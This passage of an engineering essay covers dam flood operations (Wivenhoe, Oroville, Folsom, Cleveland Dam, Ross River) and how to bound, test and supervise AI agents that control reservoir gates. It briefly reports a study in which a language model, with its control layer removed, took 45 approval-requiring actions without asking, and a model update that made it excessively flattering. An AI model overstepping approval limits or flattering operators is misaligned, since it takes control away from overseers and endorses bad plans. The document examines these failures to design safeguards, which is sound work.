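The manual left engineers some discretion, since those using a higher strategy still had to consider the aims of the lower ones. But its instructions for W2 were contradictory. W2 and W3 covered the same water levels, and a flowchart directed engineers to W2 if flows at two places downstream were likely to stay below 3,500 and 4,000 m³/s. The description of W2, four pages later, also required the release to stay below the river's natural peak, meaning its highest flow without any water from the dam.

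On 8 January the dam was already releasing 940 m³/s, and the natural peaks at the two places were only 530 and 770 m³/s. An engineer who followed the description of W2 exactly would have had to cut the release while the reservoir was rising.

Seqwater, the dam's owner, later reported that the engineers had skipped W2 and gone to W3 that morning. On 11 January, after rain so intense that it is expected less than once in 2,000 years, they moved to W4. The water peaked at 74.97 m, 73 cm below the level at which the first of three fuse plugs would have started to wash away. A fuse plug is a section of bank built to give way and release water before the main dam is in danger. *Water authority levels a dam good defence*, an account by the law firm Barry Nilsson, says that the large releases that day, together with heavy rain on the tributaries, flooded homes and businesses.

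Much of the later dispute was about forecast rain. According to Barry Nilsson, the manual required the engineers to use rainfall forecasts when choosing strategies and releases. The lake's level changed slowly enough for forecasts to matter. *Examination of Wivenhoe Dam* (Jerrard, 2012) gives the lake's area as about 108 km² at its normal full level, so when inflow exceeds outflow by 1,000 m³/s, the lake rises by only about 3 cm an hour. By releasing more on 9 January, the engineers could have left more room for the storm of the 11th, but they would have cut off bridges based on a very uncertain forecast.

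### Judging the engineers afterwards

Queensland's commission of inquiry concluded that the engineers did not consider leaving strategy W1 until the afternoon of 9 January. They raised the release at seven that evening without recording a change of strategy. The commission found that they had operated the dam in breach of the manual on 8 and 9 January, and that Seqwater's report reconstructed the strategies the engineers should have used.

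The commission recommended investigating three engineers' conduct, including how they had prepared documents about the flood, according to the Crime and Misconduct Commission's *CMC finalises examination of Wivenhoe Dam engineers' conduct*. The retired judge John Jerrard examined the material and attributed the engineers' inconsistent accounts to the contradiction in the manual, as *Wivenhoe Dam engineers cleared of wrongdoing* reports. Engineers following the flowchart could honestly have believed they were using W2 until someone pointed out its definition.

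The commission's consultant on river flows judged the operation of Wivenhoe Dam near optimal for limiting the flood. Another study estimated that Wivenhoe and a dam upstream reduced flood depths in Brisbane by 1.5 to 3 m.

The civil courts disagreed about whether Seqwater was negligent. In 2019, the Supreme Court of New South Wales found Seqwater, another water company, SunWater, and the state of Queensland liable in negligence in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority*. Nearly 7,000 people and businesses stood to benefit. Seqwater was liable for 50% of the losses, SunWater for 30% and the state for 20%. SunWater and the state settled for A$440 million, but Seqwater appealed and won in September 2021. One issue in the appeal was whether a lower standard of care protected Seqwater as a public authority, according to Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil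 Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*. In March 2022, the flood victims were still challenging the appeal result in Australia's High Court.

The inquiries and courts asked different questions, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Engineers can breach a manual and still produce a nearly optimal result, or follow it exactly and make a flood worse. Whether they took reasonable care is a third question, which depends on what they could have known at the time.

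A fair judgment therefore needs a record from the time of the decision. If the engineers had noted at seven that evening which strategy they were using, which forecast they had and why they chose the new release, the commission would not have had to reconstruct their reasoning from e-mails and spreadsheets. It could also have determined more easily whether the forecast had turned out badly or the engineers had used a good one carelessly.

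Correcting the manual took longer than clearing the engineers. A revision in September 2011 did not substantively change the strategies, according to the revision history in *Wivenhoe Dam and Somerset Dam Manual of Operational Procedures for Flood Mitigation* (2021). The major revision came in November 2014, after a study tested alternatives against many historical and simulated floods.

### Oroville and the powerhouse

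On 7 February 2017, water went through cracks and joints in the main spillway of Oroville Dam in California and lifted part of the concrete chute. The flow then eroded the weak rock underneath. Operators closed the gates to inspect the damage, but the lake kept rising.

According to the Independent Forensic Team (2018), a group of engineers who investigated the incident, managers then had to choose how much water to send down the broken chute. Sending more could destroy more of the chute and bring down an electricity transmission tower. Debris from the chute had also partly blocked the river and raised the water below the dam, which threatened to flood the powerhouse. If they sent less, the lake would flow over the emergency spillway, an ungated weir that had never carried water.

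Managers looked for what the investigators call a "sweet spot", a release just large enough to keep the lake below the weir. This left almost no margin, since any inflow above the estimate would go over the weir. At several points they also limited the release even though the danger to the powerhouse was clearly diminishing. Civil engineers and geologists had advised against this because by then they had recognised how poor the rock was below the emergency spillway.

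Water went over the weir on 11 February. The next day, erosion below the weir threatened it, and authorities ordered an evacuation. Water News Network's *Final Verdict on Oroville Dam* puts the number of evacuees at 188,000. According to FERC, operators then immediately lowered the lake through the main spillway, the damaged chute they had been trying to protect.

Limiting the release protected the powerhouse but put everyone who lived below the emergency spillway in more danger. The investigators found that the managers had not properly considered this risk. Flooding the powerhouse would have been expensive, but if the weir had collapsed, it could have sent an uncontrolled flood down the valley. Even a small chance of collapse can therefore outweigh a large chance of flooding the powerhouse.

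The original geology reports described poor rock at both spillways, but later reviews treated it as good. Better lake-level sensors would not have corrected that error. An AI agent that relied on those reviews could have made the same choice as the managers, even with accurate readings and sound arithmetic.

### Waymo's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 in California, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 during a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back the traffic behind them.

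Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) reports that the department cited cars that repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. The ban covers Waymo's permits for both regular service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

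Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that no car hit anything. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the areas that had freeway service. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year.

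A sensor fault could have contributed, but three cars having one at the same closure would be a strange coincidence. The car on Highway 280 presumably detected the patrol vehicles, since it tried to go around them, but it seems to have misinterpreted what they were doing. When many cars share the same software, such an error can recur wherever the same situation arises.

Language models have made a similar error with river data. *AQUAH* (2025) tested three models on choosing a gauge for simulating how rain runs off the land. One gauge stood just below a dam, so its readings depended on the dam's releases as well as on rainfall. The readings were accurate, so checking the gauge's accuracy would not have revealed that it was unsuitable for the task. The models chose this gauge in most runs, and even the best of them, GPT-4o, avoided it in only 40% of runs. Newer models would probably do much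 better.

### AI trials in reservoir operation

Most published tests of AI as a reservoir operator use simulations, and many of them concern water supply more than floods.

In *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a program learned to run a simulated dam by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a score. The score rewarded meeting daily water demand and avoiding overflow, and the program outperformed rules written by experts. But it made only one decision a day. In the earlier example of a rising flood, the reservoir would reach its limit in 5.6 hours, which could be before the next decision.

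*Can large language models replicate human decision-making in water system management?* (Arnold, Giuliani and Castelletti, 2025) describes a test in which a language model decided each month how much water to supply downstream. The researchers compared it with dynamic programming, a standard mathematical method for planning a series of decisions. The model held some water back against future shortages, and in some cases it did better than dynamic programming. The researchers scored it on supply shortages, so its success is weak evidence of how it would handle a flood.

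Two other trials tested more extreme conditions. Kristjansen and colleagues tested their gate controller for the Danish fjord in simulated high and low water as well as normal tides. In *MARLIN* (2025), the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro adjusted the priorities of learned controllers across several large river systems. The simulated year included flash floods, a drought and a winter storm with power failures. The system recovered from the winter storm 23% faster than controllers that only reacted. The test data came from 2024 and the model's reference material from 1950 to 2023, but the 2024 floods may still have resembled earlier ones.

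Koo and colleagues tested conditions outside the training data. They started with an optimiser that planned releases for Daecheong well but took about ten minutes per decision, and trained two faster substitutes on its results. One was a neural network that chose the release directly. The other learned only how much weight to give to the water level, the peak release and the number of schedule changes, and a simple optimiser then used those weights to calculate a release within fixed limits. The researchers used 22 historical floods for training and three for the main test. They then repeated one test flood with the water starting at 75.0 m, below the training data's minimum of 75.95 m.

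| Controller | Average peak level, three test floods | Average schedule changes | Peak level, unfamiliar start | Lowest release, unfamiliar start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow optimiser | 78.3 m | 49 | 78.5 m | 52 m³/s |
| Neural network | 78.1 m | 927 | 78.4 m | −844 m³/s |
| Learned weights, simple optimiser | 79.6 m | 24 | 79.9 m | 52 m³/s |

The network commanded a release of −844 m³/s, which would mean that the river ran backwards into the reservoir. It had learned to bring low water up to the target, but had no rule that a release cannot be negative. An impossible command like this is easier to catch than a plausible but wrong one, and the researchers suggest blocking it by substituting the minimum release.

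The bounded controller broke no limits in these tests, but it made some poor decisions. It let the water rise to within 10 cm of the reservoir's 80 m flood limit. In one of the test floods, its average peak release was 4,570 m³/s, compared with 1,899 m³/s for the slow optimiser. Koo and colleagues attribute the bounded controller's robustness to the simple optimiser, but versions of that optimiser with fixed weights each broke a limit in one of the three test floods. Checking each release against the limits may therefore not be enough if earlier decisions have let the reservoir get too full.

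The unfamiliar condition, a low reservoir in a known flood, was also mild. The tests did not include the largest flood that engineers consider possible, when good judgment matters most.

### An approved range for the agent

An approved range gives an agent some discretion without letting it choose any release it likes. For the example reservoir, the safety filter provides the minimum release, I − αA·h, where I is the inflow, A the surface area, h the room left and α the filter's setting. The usual rule that outflow must not exceed inflow provides the maximum. The width of the range is then

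I − (I − αA·h) = αA·h

With the six-hour setting, the range of releases the agent can choose from is 926 m³/s wide when the water is 2 m below the limit, 231 m³/s wide at half a metre, and zero at the limit, so its discretion shrinks as the danger to the dam grows. On a dry day with an inflow of 100 m³/s, the agent can choose any release from zero to 100 m³/s. The filter alone would let it open every gate upstream of the bathers, but this range prevents that. The agent could still raise the flow suddenly within the range, so the ramping rule has to apply as well.

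As with the other limits, separate equipment should enforce the range. The water-treatment agent in *Neuro-Agentic Control* receives extracts from the plant's manual that list alarm limits, permitted actuators and prohibited actions. Such extracts can help an agent propose sensible actions. But an agent given the 2009 Wivenhoe manual would have received both the flowchart and the description that conflicted with it, and might have followed either.

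*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) tested enforced limits in a simulated control room for an electricity grid. A layer of software let the language model use only approved analysis tools, limited how many steps it could take and required an operator's approval for any action with side effects. The rules held in all 1,416 runs across four models. When the researchers removed the layer, the main model carried out all 45 actions that needed approval without asking for it.

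In a separate set of 590 runs, the main model broke no rules but completed only 93.7% of its tasks. Limits can stop an agent from acting without permission, but they don't make its analysis correct. A reservoir agent could choose a poor release within its approved range, so the range should be narrow enough that even the worst release within it is tolerable.

### Leaving the range

Sometimes the right release lies outside the range. In the forecast example, the agent would need to release 1,244 m³/s while inflow is only 1,000 m³/s. Before doing so, it should have to submit a written reason and get approval from a person who has not already endorsed the plan. The reason should include the forecast and its probability, the reservoir space needed, the expected effect downstream, and what will happen if the forecast is wrong. The system should also save the original readings and forecast so that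 reviewers don't have to rely on the agent's explanation.

The managers at Oroville had expert advice but could override it. This suggests that such requests, like a plan to protect the powerhouse by using an untested spillway, should need approval from the person responsible for the dam's safety. The forensic team recommends that one executive have overall responsibility for dam safety and hear regularly and directly from a dam safety professional.

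After a serious error, the owner can restrict the agent to fewer conditions. California did this when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep its permits for other roads. A dam owner might let the agent control the gates in dry weather but not during floods. The owner should choose conditions that instruments can detect, such as inflow below a set value, because an agent that misreads situations may also not notice when it has left the permitted conditions. Waymo's second halt in a year suggests that owners need strong evidence that a correction works before they lift a restriction.

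A controller can also hand over automatically before it makes an error. Water levels in the training data for Daecheong ranged from 75.95 to 78.89 m. The handover should start when a forecast shows that the level will leave this range. If the controller waited until the level had left it, the water in a severe flood would already be about a metre below the limit, leaving little time for someone to take over. Checking each measurement separately also misses unfamiliar combinations, such as a normal level with an extreme inflow.

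An agent that only advises is safer where people have time to think. In *Agentic AI for Reservoir Flood Dispatching*, Yan and Hao propose using language models to interpret an operator's request and compare release plans, and separate programs to calculate the flows and water levels. They tested this design only on an illustrative case. The person receiving the advice can still make the wrong decision. At Oroville, managers overruled specialists who were right, and an operator might just as easily accept bad advice from a machine that has usually been right.

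### When the rules do not fit the flood

Critics of strict rules argue that the worst floods are those nobody planned for. Wivenhoe supports their argument, because the description of strategy W2 would have required smaller releases while the reservoir was rising. The inquiry's consultant also pointed out that no single strategy can be best for every flood. At Daecheong, the simple optimiser broke a limit with each of the three fixed sets of priorities the researchers tried, but not when the priorities changed with conditions.

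These examples are stronger evidence against rules about method, such as "never release more than the natural peak", than against limits on outcomes, such as the safety filter's. Wivenhoe's manual partly allowed for this, since W4 removed the cap on releases when the dam itself was at risk. An agent's permitted range could also widen in an emergency, but people should make that decision, just as they should set the order of priority between limits.

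Owners can find some of a manual's contradictions before a flood. The Wivenhoe case study suggests exercises in which operators use the manual to make releases in simulated floods. An AI agent could apply the manual to thousands of simulated floods and report every case where two instructions conflict. An exercise that included a moderate flood with a low natural peak downstream might have exposed the problem with W2 before January 2011.

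## Testing, maintenance and software changes

Exercises can find faults in equipment as well as in manuals. A broken turbine stops producing electricity, so someone notices within minutes. But a standby generator or an emergency trip may sit idle for years, and a fault in it has no visible effect until someone needs the equipment.

### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose an idle device develops hidden faults at a rate of λ a year, and staff test it every T years and repair whatever they find. A fault can start at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average probability of failure on demand is then approximately

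λT / 2

At 0.02 failures a year, the average chance that a system fails when needed is 0.01 with yearly tests and about 0.0008 with monthly tests. To reach the target of 1 in 1,000 for standby systems, staff would have to test about every five weeks, and to reach 1 in 10,000, every three or four days.

The formula assumes that the test reveals every fault. Suppose instead that the test misses a tenth of them, and these stay hidden until the next overhaul, which happens every ten years.

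| Test interval | Tests find every fault | Tests find 90%, overhaul finds the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.01 | 0.019 |
| Monthly | 0.0008 | 0.011 |
| Weekly | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

With the weaker test, going from monthly to weekly gains almost nothing. A more realistic test would help far more.

If each test also puts the device out of service for four hours, monthly testing makes it unavailable 0.55% of the time, compared with 0.08% from hidden faults. The interval that minimizes total unavailability is then about eleven weeks, unless staff can test when no flood is likely. The formula assumes a constant failure rate and perfect repairs, but old machinery wears out and repairs can introduce new faults.

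Lewin and colleagues write that the engines of standby diesel generators have a very poor reliability record if they aren't regularly tested under load. Starting an engine for a few minutes shows that the battery and starter work, but not whether the generator can lift a gate or will overheat after an hour.

Neglect can build up gradually. Lewin and colleagues note that owners may put less effort into testing gates they seldom use, especially when budgets are tight and experienced staff leave. At a large reservoir, maintenance workers may assume there will be time to repair a gate during a flood, while operators wait until the last minute to open it, which leaves no time for the repair.

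### Folsom's sticking gate

At Folsom Dam in California, a fault grew for decades in a gate that seemed to work. On 17 July 1995, the lake was nearly full and the power plant was out of service, so an operator began opening a radial gate to keep the river flowing. When the gate was open about 2.4 ft (73 cm), the operator felt an unusual vibration and stopped the motor. Within about five seconds, one side of the gate had swung open like a door.

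The flow reached about 1,130 m³/s, roughly a third of what the channel downstream could safely carry, and nobody was hurt. The operator raised the alarm and drove 7 miles to the next dam to help open its gates so that the extra water would not overtop it. Folsom Lake lost nearly 40% of its stored water, and repairs cost about $20 million, according to the case study *Folsom Dam (California, 1995)*.

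A radial gate turns on large steel pins, and friction resists the turning. The resisting moment is

M = μ · N · r

where μ is the coefficient of friction, N the force on the pin and r the pin's radius. This moment bends the gate's arms whenever the gate moves. Folsom's designers had left it out of their calculations, which was normal at the time. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Failure of Radial (Tainter) Gates under Normal Operational Conditions* (2019) gives a μ of 0.15 for the new gate and 0.22 to 0.28 when it failed. Friction was therefore bending the arms roughly 50% to 90% harder. Rain and spray had corroded the pins, and staff had been greasing them less often.

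The gate had worked for nearly 40 years without reported problems, but it had rarely been tested under demanding conditions. Since 1958, nobody had opened it more than 2 ft with more than 40 ft of water behind it. The force of water on a gate grows roughly with the square of the depth, so a test at half the depth puts only about a quarter of the load on the pins.

Even a full-load test can miss rising friction if staff record only whether the gate moved. In the bureau's example of a simpler gate, the moment from friction rises by two thirds. This raises the load on the upper arm from 78% to 97% of its strength and, by the bureau's scale, the chance of failure from between 1% and 10% to more than 90%. The gate would probably have passed the earlier test and might have failed at the next. Staff who measured the friction each time would have seen the margin shrinking.

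The bureau recommends that owners exercise gates every year and inspect them thoroughly every three years. If owners do this and find nothing wrong, the bureau's risk teams may cut the estimated chance of failure by up to a factor of ten. That factor is a judgment, since Folsom is the only recorded American failure of this kind. Norwegian researchers report five more failures, according to a Bureau of Reclamation presentation.

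Successful tests can also make a known defect seem less urgent. At Callide Dam in Queensland, the steel ropes holding the gates' counterweights had slowly stretched. An inspection in 2011 found that the counterweights' lower wheels had moved beyond their guides. According to Wiliem, Keogh and Thomas, the repair got a lower priority because regular tests and two floods had shown the gates working well. But those tests showed only that the gates had worked despite the stretch so far, and the ropes were still stretching.

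### The Cleveland Dam release

Maintenance can cause a gate to open. At Guernsey Dam in Wyoming in 1986, a painting contractor left rubbish inside a drum gate, a hollow steel gate that floats on water in a chamber beneath it. The rubbish blocked the drain, so the gate filled with water, lost its buoyancy and partly opened, according to *Drum gates are complex mechanical systems*, a review of such incidents.

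Cleveland Dam near Vancouver also has a drum gate, 21 m wide and 7 m high. It holds back drinking water above a narrow canyon on the Capilano River where people fish. In 2001 the gate lowered unexpectedly and trapped four fishermen. The owner, Metro Vancouver, followed a consultant's advice and replaced the mechanical controls with an automatic electronic system.

Metro Vancouver (2020) says an unplanned release occurred in 2002 while it was commissioning the new system. One of its officials mentioned "several events of uncontrolled release" from that period, according to CTV News' *'Human error,' computer system responsible for fatal spill from B.C. dam*. WorkSafeBC, the provincial workplace regulator, ordered a written lockout policy to prevent the spillway from opening accidentally, New West Record's *Metro blames fatal dam disaster on human error* reports.

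Metro Vancouver added a river gauge, redundant measuring systems and more alarms for its staff. It considered a public warning system but decided against one because of technical difficulties. Safety reviews in 2009 and 2016 both recommended an audible public alarm, according to CTV News' *Most recent reports show Metro Vancouver fell behind safety recommendations* (2021), but the dam still had none in 2020.

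On 1 October 2020, at about 1:40 pm, the gate at Cleveland Dam began to lower during maintenance. The flow just downstream rose from 50 to 325 m³/s and the river from 1.8 to 4 m, according to the case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*. One witness saw the water rise about 3 m within three minutes. Some people climbed the canyon wall by holding on to trees. The river swept at least five people downstream and killed two of them, a father and son.

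A week later Metro Vancouver named "human error related to programming of the control system" as the clearest contributing factor. By the end of the month it had dismissed three employees. WorkSafeBC accepted the owner's incident report without issuing further orders, and in January 2023 police and prosecutors confirmed they would not file charges, according to Metro Vancouver's *Cleveland Dam Updates*.

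Those updates don't identify the programming error. It could have been a wrong limit, a test value that someone forgot to remove, or a faulty new instruction, and each needs a different safeguard. The updates also don't explain who checked the programming, how a mistake in it could move a gate under maintenance, or whether the staff alarms sounded. The case study, which the owner's staff reviewed, doesn't answer these questions either. Dismissing three people may have been justified, but it doesn't show other dam owners what to correct.

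After the accident, Metro Vancouver physically locked the gate, and when it tested the gate in early 2021, it kept the lake level below the gate so that no water could escape. Either precaution would probably have prevented the deaths on 1 October, whatever the error was. Testing without water is right for new software, but it puts no water load on the gate and would miss a fault like Folsom's. Staff therefore also need to test the gate under load, after clearing people from the river.

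In spring 2021 the owner installed the first public alarms and an emergency override for the gate. By April 2022 the owner had seven alarms along the river. A fuller evacuation system, with lights, sirens and river-level markers, is due in 2027. The owner tests the alarms silently every day and audibly every month, according to Metro Vancouver's *Cleveland Dam Safety Enhancements Program*. The silent test presumably covers only the electronics, so a broken siren could go unnoticed for up to a month.

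### Proving the automatic gates at Ross River

Ross River Dam, above Townsville in Queensland, got three automatic radial gates in 2007. Its designers had concluded that gates under a programmable controller posed less risk than gates run only by operators. The state's dam regulator preferred to keep an operator on site full time until the system was "proved". According to Ayre, Gillespie and colleagues, a flood operations team therefore monitored the dam during floods throughout commissioning.

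A team like this can catch gross mistakes, such as a gate that opens at the wrong level, but it can't prove high reliability by watching a few floods. If a system works in three independent floods without a failure, its chance of failure could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence. After n floods without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n when n is large, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 floods.

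The 2019 flood tested the gates much harder, raising the reservoir 2.3 m above its previous record. The gates began to open automatically at 1:26 pm on 30 January, when the water reached the trigger level. They were fully open on the evening of 3 February, and the release peaked at 1,888 m³/s, against an inflow of around 4,500 m³/s. These figures come from BMT's *Independent Review of Ross River Flooding, February 2019* (2019).

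The gates were switched from automatic to manual control four times, for about 100 hours in all. The rules allowed this only when Townsville's council directed it. BMT found that manual control made flooding no worse anywhere. Under the standard automatic rules, water levels would have been up to 10 cm higher in some areas, though part of that difference may arise because BMT's model of automatic operation included slightly more water.

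In the 2019 flood, the automatic system opened the gates on time, and people then improved slightly on its rules. This one flood modestly supports having both automatic gates and operators. It doesn't settle the disagreement between the designers and the regulator, because the designers had compared automatic gates with operators alone.

BMT also found that the reservoir level instrument appears to have malfunctioned, with readings up to 15 cm off at times, and that there was no backup recording of the level. Such errors would affect either method. The gates open in steps at set levels, so an error of that size could trigger a step too early or too late. Because the reservoir covers about 57 km² when full, an error of 15 cm over an hour would also throw an inflow estimate off by about 2,400 m³/s, more than half the peak inflow.

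People outside the dam also had trouble keeping track of who was in control. In an e-mail sent at 5:34 am on 1 February and released by the Queensland Department of the Premier and Cabinet, an official reported that the gates were on automatic but was "not sure if they went to manual overnight". According to BMT's timeline, the gates first went to manual at 11:40 that morning. If an AI agent shares control with people, every screen and status report should show whether the agent or a person is moving the gates.

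### When the agent changes

A controller's record of handling floods successfully is good evidence only while the controller stays the same. AI agents can change often. The provider may release a new model, an engineer may edit the prompt (the agent's standing instructions), or someone may add a tool or replace a manual the agent consults. Dam owners should treat each change as a modification to the plant, with a written reason, a second reviewer, tests, and a way to reverse it.

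A small change can have effects its author never considered. At Taum Sauk, an engineer changed the voting rule for the backup probes for consistency. At Braskereidfoss, an upgrade replaced a clear alarm message with a vague one.

Language models can change in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days because the update had made it excessively flattering. The company later said that its routine tests and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was off. It had no specific test for flattery before release, a gap similar to the one in the tests of the new Rhine controller. Flattery could be dangerous in an agent that advises operators if it means agreeing with a tired person's bad plan.

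A new version of an agent can have a better average score and still fail in situations that the old version handled safely. Suppose the old version handles 980 of 1,000 simulated floods safely and the new one handles 985. Ten of the new version's 15 failures might be floods that the old one handled safely. Staff know the old version's weaknesses and may have set limits around them, but those limits may not cover the new failures. The owner should therefore run both versions on the same floods and examine every case that got worse.

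The owner also needs to control when changes arrive. If a provider can replace the model without changing its name, the agent may change without anyone at the dam deciding that it should, so the contract should specify the exact model version. Engineers should change one thing at a time where they can, and they should change nothing when a flood is forecast. An urgent security fix is harder to postpone, so it may be safer to disconnect the agent until engineers have tested the fix.

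Software changes are a strong argument for keeping interlocks simple and separate from the agent. Each new version of the agent needs a new track record, while earlier tests of an unchanged interlock still count as evidence.

### Testing with the gates disconnected

Tests can start with recorded emergencies. Engineers give the agent the readings from an old flood in order and examine its commands. This needs few resources and is realistic, but the recorded water levels don't change in response to the agent's commands. If it opens a gate an hour earlier than the operators did, the later readings no longer show what the water level would have been.

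A simulator solves this by recalculating the water level from the water balance after each command. Engineers can then add a frozen sensor, a stuck gate, a power cut or a misleading maintenance note, and combine them. The simulator should also return believable gate positions. Otherwise the agent may conclude that the gates are broken, and the test will measure its response to that rather than to the planned faults.

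Simulation makes it possible to test the agent on the 3,000 floods. If each decision took 34 seconds, the average in the heater trial described earlier, and each flood required 100 decisions, the tests would take about 118 days on one computer or just over a day on 100. Passing them would show that the agent rarely fails in floods like the simulated ones, but it would be no evidence that bathers downstream are safe if the simulator's designers left them out.

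The agent can then run beside the real controller, with live readings but no connection to the hoists, while staff compare its proposals with what the operators do. This can take months, since staff learn little from quiet weeks. The agent should first move a real gate in dry weather, within a narrow range, with staff at the dam and nobody in the river below.

The Cleveland Dam accident is a reason to disconnect the hoist's power physically during the earlier tests. A "test mode" setting in software depends on the same programming that the engineers are testing. A switch in the hoist's power supply, locked open with a key, keeps the hoist off even if that setting is wrong.

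### Bypasses that outlast their reason

Staff sometimes have to bypass a protective device to test or repair it, and they may forget to restore it. An interlock with the failure rate used above and monthly tests has a 0.08% chance of being broken at a given moment. If staff also forget and leave it bypassed for one week a year, it is unavailable 2.0% of the time, about 24 times as much.

Each bypass should therefore have a named owner, a reason, a substitute protection and an expiry time, and the control room display should show it until it ends. The agent should be able to read the list of active bypasses, so that it doesn't rely on a protection that is switched off, but it should not be able to create or extend a bypass.

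When a bypass expires, the right response depends on what the bypass does. If staff have disabled a high-water trip, the trip should normally turn back on automatically. If they have locked a gate because a worker is underneath, an expired timer must never unlock it. The timer should alert the person who holds the key, and then that person's supervisor.

### Running the dam without the agent

Manual operation is also a standby system, and operators' skills can fade unnoticed. Suppose a fifth of a dam's trained operators leave or get out of practice each year. By the same formula, about a tenth of the operators would be unready on average with yearly drills, and about one in 40 with drills every three months. Lewin and colleagues recommend that everyone who may have to operate the gates take part in regular tests, which also gives them practice in finding faults.

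Some people who work on AI safety want plants to prove that their staff can run them without AI. One version of the proposal would require staff to show they can do this for 72 hours under stress, and the owner would measure how long they take to gain stable control. After an AI failure, the AI would return first as an adviser while people kept running the plant.

The proposal would let an inspector watch a test instead of relying on a sentence in a manual. It would also expose practical problems that are easy to miss on paper, such as a screen that only the agent can interpret or a missing key to the control room. Seventy-two hours is a lot to ask, though. The longest manual period at Ross River in 2019 was about 46 hours, and the dam's operators had ordinary controls and a working mobile phone network.

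For a spillway, how quickly operators can take over matters more than how many hours they can keep going, so a team could pass a three-day endurance test and still take over too slowly. In the large flood from the earlier table, the example reservoir is 50 cm below its limit and rises 54 cm an hour if the gates stay where they are. If operators take half an hour to get control and the gates need another half hour to open fully, the water peaks about 10 cm below the limit. If they take an hour to get control, the water passes the limit before they move a gate.

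A drill on real gates can send water down the river or leave a setting wrong, and a drill in calm weather shows little about how operators would handle a night when 15 plants are sending alarms. Owners can run frequent drills on a simulator and occasional ones at the dam, with the agent switched off and the interlocks on. Some drills should be unannounced and include a failed sensor or a blocked road.

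Requiring proof before the agent takes control is reasonable only where people can operate the gates themselves. Where they can't, for example because one control room would have to work dozens of gates by hand in the same storm, the owner needs a simpler automatic controller as the fallback, like the independent one at Caderousse. The owner has to test that controller, and the switch to it, on the same schedule as any other standby device.
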